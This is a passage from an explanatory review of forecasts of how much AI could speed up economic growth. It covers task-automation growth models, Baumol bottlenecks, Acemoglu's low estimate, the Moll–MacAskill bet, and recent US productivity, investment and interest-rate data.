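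The extreme scenario also needs far more investment than usual. The capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output in the model, so companies would have to spend about two years' worth of normal GDP on the extra capital in three and a half years, on top of their usual investment. The authors acknowledge that this is more than normal saving would provide, but reply that investors around the world finance computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build. The amount of investment needed makes 15.4% look too high even if AI takes over work as fast as they assume. If no extra capital were available, GDP would probably be about 13% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

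The three paths hardly differ before 2028. Even so, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading and how much it raises productivity, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Readers who disagree with the assumptions can enter their own in an online tool, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

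### Even odds by 2100

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a chance of about 50% that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. Because this estimate covers both events, their chance of explosive growth given AI that can broadly replace human labour must be higher. They say Davidson's 2021 report put the chance of explosive growth this century at only 30%, even if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

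They considered nine objections and found none of them decisive. Their answers to three of the main ones are:

- **Regulation could slow AI down.** They take this seriously, but think it would need lasting cooperation among many countries, while the rewards for defecting grew and the cost of training AI fell.
- **Land, energy or other scarce inputs will stop growth.** They reply that critics rarely calculate where the limit lies. A resource can limit output in the end and still allow a hundredfold expansion first.
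- **People will prefer goods and services made by people.** They think this objection often underestimates AI that can flexibly do almost any human job.

The first answer is less convincing now than it was in 2023, since governments have already used export controls to keep advanced models off the market for weeks. Local rules on housing, medicine and power lines may also be enough to slow growth in a particular country, even without worldwide regulation. The second answer shifts the burden of proof to the critics, which is fair if they say explosive growth is impossible. But optimists who expect it soon also need to give numbers for land, energy and construction.

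Erdil and Besiroglu warn against confidence in their own estimate because it applies growth models to conditions that no economy has ever experienced.

### What the fast results assume

Growth of 15% or more in these models depends on machines replacing people in a large share of all work, and usually in nearly all of it, including physical work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division across the wider literature. High forecasts assume AGI that improves itself, while low ones assume small gains from models like GPT-4 and slow adoption. The paper also warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people have found it hard to expand the economy without using more energy and materials. Most of the growth models don't subtract such damage from the extra output.

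For fast growth to last, it must also be cheap to replace a worker, people must invest a large part of the proceeds, and companies must get permits, power and materials quickly enough to build. These conditions are easier to overlook than the one about AI, because a few numbers in a model can satisfy all of them. In Korinek and Suh's model, for instance, changing only the investment rate reduced growth from 18% to 2.5%.

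Models that share these assumptions are not independent evidence for them. The same few economists also wrote much of this work. Korinek is an author of the 18% scenario, the Anthropic paper and the review with Trammell, and Erdil and Besiroglu both worked on GATE.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are at or below 1, according to Trammell and Korinek, so machines have so far needed people to work with them. An AI that could do every job would change that elasticity, and past data could not have revealed the change. The models therefore strongly support the idea that such an AI could bring very fast growth, but they provide almost no evidence about when, or whether, machines will be able to do the last and hardest parts of people's work.

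## Growth models in which bottlenecks limit the gains

Most economists who expect slower growth accept that AI will do much of the work people do now, but they doubt it will soon do enough of that work to make growth rapid. As machines make something plentiful, its price falls, and people spend a larger share of their income on what machines still can't make cheaply.

William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s using the example of a string quartet. Factories learned to make the same goods with far fewer workers, but a Beethoven quartet still takes four players as long as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay had to rise along with factory pay to keep people entering the profession, so concerts became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Lemoine (2026), in *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?*, calls it the usual explanation of why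 American plumbers earn several times as much as plumbers in poor countries for the same work, though he thinks it is only a partial one. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

The shift in spending affects measured growth because an economy's growth rate is the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose goods made by AI account for 10% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 6.8%. If AI goods become so cheap that they account for only 2% of spending, the economy grows by about 3%, even if output of AI goods still grows by 50%.

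Computers seem to have followed this pattern. The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Computing power grew very quickly over that time, but its price fell even faster. These figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres, so the share could rise again.

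### Half the tasks, or nine tenths

Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI then takes over some of the tasks, while the workers on the others carry on as before. If each task's output starts at 1, total output is

1 / (AI's share of tasks / output per AI task + people's share of tasks / output per human task)

where the shares are shares of total cost at the start. If AI becomes limitlessly productive, the first fraction shrinks to zero. When AI does the tasks that made up half of total cost, output is therefore 1/0.5, or twice what it was. When AI does nine tenths, output rises tenfold.

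A doubling over 15 years is growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise is 16.6%. Over 40 years, the same gains are only 1.7% and 5.9% a year. The growth rate therefore depends mainly on how much work is left to people and how fast companies adopt AI.

The example leaves out something important, which is that workers who lose their tasks can move to the remaining ones. If AI does half the tasks, the other half can have twice as many workers, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. If AI does nine tenths, the remaining tasks can have ten times as many workers, and output rises 100-fold. The table gives the rise in output when AI is limitlessly productive:

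| Elasticity | Half automated, workers don't move | Half automated, workers move | Nine tenths automated, workers don't move | Nine tenths automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Even with an elasticity of 0.2, an 18-fold rise over 15 years would mean growth of 21% a year. But a programmer can't become a nurse or an electrician in a month, and extra workers don't help much where the scarce input is land or a licence. The truth is probably between the two versions.

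These choices explain some surprisingly low estimates. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. This result follows if the elasticity is about 0.2 and nobody moves to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

### Past automation

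Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. The results below are from the March 2026 version of their paper, which they call preliminary. They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

The baseline covers growth from people getting better at their tasks and from every other source except machines. From 1950 to 2023, TFP in American private business grew by 1.2% a year, the baseline was about −0.1%, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35. Machines must therefore have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people did.

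Jones and Tonetti attribute most of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They calculate that 87% of that growth would not have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the same rate. When the list of automated tasks is fixed, better machines soon add little to growth because the tasks people still do limit output.

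Two parts of Jones and Tonetti's method are shaky. They had no records of which tasks companies had automated and when, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that companies tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

Their model also implies that handing a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because companies switch as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. But AI may not arrive so gradually. If a new model can do thousands of tasks at a tenth of the cost of a worker, companies gain a lot as soon as they start using it.

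Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which is low but has some support. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because companies can respond to high wages by automating more tasks. They then simulate the future in two ways:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
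- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where TFP grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti call even the faster explosion "notably slow". Forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2030 would agree, but growth before 2060 is not slow by ordinary standards. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by 2040. So a model with strong bottlenecks can still produce double-digit growth within 14 years, if machines spread through the whole economy as quickly as they did through computer manufacturing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

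### Jones's two futures

Jones set out the wider argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for economists that describes two extreme possibilities for the next 25 to 30 years.

In the fast scenario, AI first makes programmers more productive and then automates most coding. Companies run billions of virtual researchers, who invent better chips, robots and medicines, and the robots take over physical work. Jones considers every step possible and thinks the early ones have already begun.

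In the other scenario, AI is "business as usual". American growth stayed at about 2% a year through inventions such as electricity and the internet. Perhaps it would have slowed without them, and AI may be the next invention needed to maintain that rate.

Jones expects something in between. People still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test, so most of the gain will come only when machines can do nearly everything. Growth could then exceed 5% a year. In a talk based on the essay, he still said that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

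His estimate that free, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer is less convincing. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP today, but that share reflects how people use software at its current prices and abilities. Software that could do a lawyer's or an engineer's job would replace spending that now counts as legal fees or salaries.

Jones co-wrote Anthropic's economic scenarios and has been on leave from Stanford to work for the company since 30 June 2026. Anthropic approached him only after he had finished the essay.

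### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more optimistic about AI than most sceptics of fast growth. They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory allows explosive economic growth. But they call growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least twice the usual rate. They stress that this baseline is not a forecast.

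They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and technology advances explosively.

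Rapid growth may require less automation than these models imply. In the GATE model, Epoch AI found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. Weak links would still allow growth of 20% for three to five years. At GATE's elasticity of about 0.6, limitless productivity in 30% of tasks would raise output 1.7-fold, or 2.5-fold if all the displaced workers moved to other tasks. However, companies would have to hand over nearly a third of all work to AI in that time, and no earlier technology has spread so fast.

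The assumption about spending restates Baumol's point. Moll and Imas list several kinds of spending that AI might not reach, including "messy jobs", scarce physical inputs and services that people want from a person. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports that a new book by three economists makes a similar case, arguing that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest, not the hardest. Coey (2025) replies that methods of production change, and that when something stays scarce, companies have a strong incentive to find a substitute. Recordings, for example, let one quartet play to millions of people. This reply is persuasive over several decades but weaker over ten years, and Coey concedes that code is unlikely to replace houses.

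A shortage of buyers seems more likely to interrupt fast growth than to prevent it. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle complains that economists studying AI almost always ask how much more the economy could produce and rarely what people would want from it. In the fastest of Anthropic's scenarios, 12% of workers are unemployed, and people without wages buy less. But that income goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it on building more. Governments can also respond, as the journalist Timothy Lee pointed out in criticising predictions of mass unemployment that ignore fiscal and monetary policy (quoted in Rinehart's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, 2024). With such high productivity, a government could pay generous benefits without causing much inflation.

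Cyberattacks would have to be extraordinarily destructive to keep growth in single digits by themselves. If attacks destroyed 2% of output every year, the economy would be 2% smaller but would grow just as fast. Jones describes a worse possibility, in which weak links slow the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. Such an attack could also lead governments and companies to restrict AI, which would probably reduce growth more than the damage itself.

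Moll and Imas's last assumption, explosive progress in technology, is the most doubtful of the five, but growth may not depend on it at first. Cotra has argued that a year or two after AI starts to surpass human researchers, it could produce molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that people who make such claims have thought too little about what it would take to build the physical technology. The objection seems fair, but in Anthropic's extreme scenario growth reaches 15.4% even though AI adds almost nothing to the stock of ideas. Faster research therefore matters more for sustaining double-digit growth than for starting it.

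The five assumptions are also related. An AI that could do most of the work in the economy would be good at research and at building robots, so if the first assumption is true, several of the others become more likely. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore understate the chance that all five are true. If each had a 60% chance, for example, multiplying would give about 8%.

### The bet

Moll has bet publicly on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked a combined $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using the earlier peak as the baseline prevents a rebound from a recession from counting as a boom. The parties also agreed to divide GDP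 by the number of humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as people.

At 4:1 odds, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so someone who put the chance at 25% and someone who put it at 1% could happily take opposite sides. Someone on MacAskill's side might want a probability above 20% before betting, because they would collect any winnings in a much richer world, where money is less useful. MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

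The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay's. Moll would win the bet if growth reached 12% a year in 2032 and 2033, even though he and Imas called such growth extremely unlikely.

### Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Daron Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of the range. He published it in 2024, and it measures the effect of the AI of that time, with modest improvements, over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

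1. AI can affect tasks worth 20% of GDP.
2. It will be profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years.
3. AI cuts labour costs on the automated tasks by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of those tasks.

The product is 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66% over the decade, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's scenarios:

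| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those that companies automate | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 2.1 points |

Korinek and colleagues define the inputs slightly differently and measure the saving on a logarithmic scale, so their column doesn't multiply out exactly. Acemoglu's inputs each differ from Aghion and Bunel's by at most a factor of three, but together these differences produce a tenfold gap.

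Progress since 2024 has made the first three of Acemoglu's inputs look too low. The figure for tasks that AI can affect came from a study of what GPT-4 could help with. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, compared with up to 27 hours for the best models now. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where automation was often unprofitable because of the cost of building a separate system for each job. A company can now use one general model for many jobs. The 27% was an average from early experiments in which people used chatbots for writing and customer service, not agents that complete whole projects. Labour's share is the only input that doesn't depend directly on what AI can do.

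Acemoglu acknowledges this progress. In October 2026 he wrote that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", though he worries that companies are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). His estimate is best read as applying to a technology that companies have since replaced.

Even with better inputs, the formula cannot test whether growth could be explosive, because it is an approximation for small changes and leaves out extra investment, faster research and machines that build machines. If AI could do every task, companies automated all of them and costs fell to zero, the formula would still give only 53.5% over ten years, or 4.4% a year. A low result is therefore not evidence against growth of 15%.

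### Slow adoption

Slow adoption is a separate limit from weak links, because companies can take decades to use a machine for work it can already do. In the Stone Center's approximation of Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI raises productivity by about 14% by 2030. If companies used the same AI for 20% of the suitable work instead of 60%, the gain would be less than 5%.

Bottlenecks are central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, in which the AI Futures Project disputes this view, quotes their passage on fields where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations in these fields mostly still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. For example, hospitals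 adopted a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

The usual pace of past technological change supports the bottleneck models. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until their owners rearranged the whole building around many small motors.

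By November 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani, they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took the automation of AI research seriously. They still argued that human and organisational change would determine how fast AI affects society. Their position no longer depends on AI improving slowly, so it is much harder to refute with new benchmark results.

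The best reply is that AI can do part of the work of adopting AI. An AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, learn its procedures from its documents and train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. If AI becomes as flexible as a good remote worker, a company could take it on much as it would a new employee. New companies built around AI could also take customers from older ones that refuse to change.

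This would probably shorten delays a great deal in software, marketing and finance, where most of the work happens on computers and new companies can enter easily. It would help less in medicine, construction or law. AI can design a clinical trial in an afternoon, but doctors still have to follow patients for a year or more. A start-up also can't take business from hospitals or courts without a licence or a change in the law. Those industries could therefore hold back the whole economy even after AI can do most of their work.

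## What economic data and markets show so far

American labour productivity, the output that people produce per hour worked, rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is only slightly faster than the long-run average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026):

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
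| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9% |

The 4.9% is the least reliable figure in the table. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in the quarter, and 4.9% is the growth that would result if that pace continued for a year. Converting the quarterly figure to an annual rate also multiplies any error in it by about four. The bureau first reported 3.6%, then raised its estimate mainly because output turned out to be about 0.3% higher.

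The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises past productivity figures. In March 2026, it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. In December it called 4.9% the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the 5.2% figure in between. The March release also raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours than the bureau first estimated. That 0.2-point revision is as large as many estimates of AI's entire effect on productivity growth.

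Productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If 2% of workers leave the labour force and each had produced half the average, output per worker rises by about 1% even though none of the remaining workers produces more. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* describes this happening in the US, where tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction.

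Another reason for doubt is that productivity growth picked up before generative AI spread. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the improvement to earlier causes. They think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far but expect it to become large.

### Industries and jobs

If AI is already raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be improving fastest. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found this pattern in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, but also found that a few industries accounted for most of the national gain. In charts from the Kansas City Fed (2026), productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster per year in industries with 10 percentage points more AI adoption. Adoption explained 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries,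 but only 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

The information sector, which includes software and publishing, is the most promising case of AI-driven productivity growth. Its productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But productivity in industries highly exposed to AI was already growing faster than in others. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen compared industries with high, medium and low exposure and found that each group's trend had stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups would be better evidence of AI's effect than fast growth in one of them.

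Employers are hiring slowly. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that they added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and cut jobs in November. Over the year to the third quarter, business output rose 2.6% while hours worked rose only 0.2%. AI and lower immigration are both possible causes of this pattern.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). Soto and colleagues say early evidence points to slower hiring of young people, not more layoffs. But Carollo and colleagues call the overall effects on the labour market small and mixed.

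### Spending on data centres

The AI boom affects output in two ways that people easily confuse. Companies' spending on data centres raises demand now, but that effect disappears if the spending stops. AI may also let workers produce more per hour.

How much AI investment adds to GDP depends mostly on imports. If a company buys a $100,000 server containing $90,000 of imported equipment, investment rises by $100,000, but statisticians subtract the $90,000 of imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds only $10,000.

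Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to growth differ depending on whether they subtract imports. Gizmodo reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to information technology investment, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" that year. Furman's figure counted investment before subtracting imports. Using a similar method, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, gets 50% of growth for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

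The net effect of AI investment and imports on GDP growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The Federal Reserve economists estimate that in late 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They put the net contribution in early 2026 at 0.73 points. In the third quarter, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled out.

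In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP ($840 billion a year), which is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. In the model, the extra spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices have also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total increase to 0.6%.

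These effects are on the level of output, so the boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. In Furman's model, output is about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP. If the boom ends and AI shares lose their gains, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the following year. These estimates come from one model and leave out productivity gains, but they show that data-centre construction is not the start of explosive growth.

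The boom also takes resources from other investment. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

### Productivity gains from using AI

Estimates of the second effect are less certain because nobody records how much output comes from using AI. Alexander Bick and colleagues surveyed American workers and estimated from their reported time savings that generative AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% between late 2022 and mid-2025, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. This is an upper estimate because workers can misjudge how much time they save and may not spend all of it on extra work.

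Forecasts for the coming years also vary widely. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and later lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2. Even Anthropic's lowered estimate would only return productivity growth to its late-1990s rate.

Some economists think the gains are already visible. Alex Imas came to this view in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after the large upward revision to the national figures. Furman also sees a small gain, but calls the signs debatable. His caution seems right, because the pickup began before generative AI and the data change so much between releases.

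Labour productivity can also rise when companies give workers more equipment, even if efficiency does not improve. Fortune (2026) suggests this is one reason some productivity measures look stronger than others. Total factor productivity excludes this effect.

### Workplace studies

Studies of individual workplaces find much larger gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-service agents whose employer gradually introduced a chat assistant. They compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and found that it raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

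Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found an even larger effect in three randomized trials with 4,867 software developers, who completed 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. Both studies tested tools that are now very old, so today's effects could be much larger.

In a larger trial, described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom were randomly assigned an AI assistant. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or type of other work they did. They also worked less outside normal hours, so the saved time may have made their lives easier, but national output figures don't count that benefit.

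In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official employment records. Workers who used AI saved about 3% of their working time on average, but their earnings and hours did not measurably change.

Suppose a task takes up 10% of all working hours and AI lets people do 25% more of it per hour. The same work then takes 20% less time, which frees 2% of all working hours. If only 40% of the people who do the task use AI, the saving falls to 0.8%. If they spend half of the saved time on useful work, the economy gains about 0.4%. Over four years, that is 0.1 points a year, too little to detect in the national figures.

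Companies lose some of the gain in other ways. A programmer who writes code faster may still wait for a colleague to review it, and the company may have to rebuild its systems before AI can use them. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that quality can also fall when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so they may miss some of the extra advice that clients get if AI makes legal advice cheaper.

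Surveys of executives support this explanation. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. In the underlying paper, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), more than 80% of companies reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption in the US was common but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

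### The productivity J-curve

Gains may also be late because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalised this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology invest in new procedures, training and data. National statistics record the cost of this work but mostly leave out its value.

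A company with 100 workers might sell $10 million of services a year. If it moves five workers from serving customers to redesigning the business around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million, measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five workers are building something valuable. If the redesign later lets all 100 workers produce 10% more, sales rise to $11 million. Measured productivity falls before rising above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape.

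The same omission makes productivity look too high later, because the statistics count the extra sales but not the earlier investment that made them possible. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that including such investment would have made total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

There is some direct evidence of a J-curve for AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used US census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread, and found that adopting AI reduced productivity at first. Companies that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, provided they survived. Looking only at survivors could overstate the later gains, because companies that never benefited from AI may have disappeared from the data.

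Supporters of the J-curve can explain away any disappointing result unless they also predict who will gain and when. A weak national figure could mean that gains are delayed or that there are none. If gains are only delayed, companies that reorganised in 2024 should overtake similar companies that did not, and those that reorganised in 2026 should follow about two years later. If the early group still has no lead after several years, there are probably no gains.

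For now, light use is a simpler explanation than the J-curve. *Firm Data on AI* found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so many companies have probably not started the expensive reorganisation that the theory describes.

### Interest rates

Financial markets could reveal expectations long before output changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which exclude inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect a catastrophe also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. Economists often write this as

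real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of catastrophe + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With θ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If impatience is 1% and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Certain growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 2% annual risk of extinction would add 2 points.

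Investors are not certain, however, so the effect should be smaller. Suppose that with some probability, growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year five years from now. By the end of ten years, people would then be 3.4 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. With θ = 1, a ten-year real interest rate should rise by about this much:

| Probability of the jump | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
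| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 2 points |
| 50% | 4.4 points |
| 100% | 13 points |

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

The ten-year US Treasury rate has since risen, by about one percentage point over the past year according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). If the whole increase were in real (inflation-adjusted) terms and came from expectations of explosive growth, it would correspond to about a 13% chance of the jump in this example. The true figure is probably lower, since the increase has more ordinary explanations. Most observers attribute it mainly to AI spending, while Baker suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher.

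AI spending can raise interest rates even if nobody expects superintelligence. Companies borrow to build data centres, shareholders spend some of their gains, and chip prices push up inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes all three and adds that weaker housing investment has so far offset the effect of data centres. Higher rates are therefore poor evidence of short timelines, although low rates would still be evidence against widespread belief in them.

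Even that inference has problems. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that extra money becomes less useful as people get richer, but if AI creates things that people badly want and can't buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they may save more now to afford them. They may also save more if they expect income to go mainly to people who own machines. Extra saving for either reason would hold rates down.

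Investors may also be wrong. A fund that correctly predicts an explosion in 2035 could lose money for years before others agree, so few funds will bet much on it. Interest rates roughly reflect the beliefs of the people with most of the money, many of whom may never have thought about superintelligence.

### Revenue and valuations

Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful. Carollo and colleagues say that AI model developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI adds to the economy. Customers may get far more value than they pay for, or they may be paying for experiments they later abandon. Some revenue also replaces spending on older software.

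Furman calculates that seven companies account for about 40% of the rise in the total value of US public companies since ChatGPT was released. Their combined value has more than tripled since then, while that of all the other companies has risen by about 50%.

These prices reflect expected profits rather than expected growth in output. If investors value a company at 20 times its annual profit, a $1 trillion company needs to earn $50 billion a year, or about 0.15% of US GDP. It could do so by taking customers from competitors in an economy that grows at 2%. AI could also make output grow very fast while competition kept the profits of AI companies low. High valuations therefore show that investors expect AI to be very profitable, but not that they expect explosive growth.

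### Predictions that can already be checked

Writing in AI Frontiers in May 2026, Shenk compared rival forecasts and proposed tests based on three disagreements: which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will let companies use it, and whether it can automate research.

| What to watch | Slow-growth forecasts predict | Fast-growth forecasts predict | Evidence in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages by occupation | Copywriters' pay falls, but pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up | Gaps between occupations shrink as AI masters harder tasks | No sign of shrinking gaps |
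| Adoption by industry | It stalls where regulation, licensing and liability are strict | It speeds up in industries such as health care | Below 10% in most sectors |
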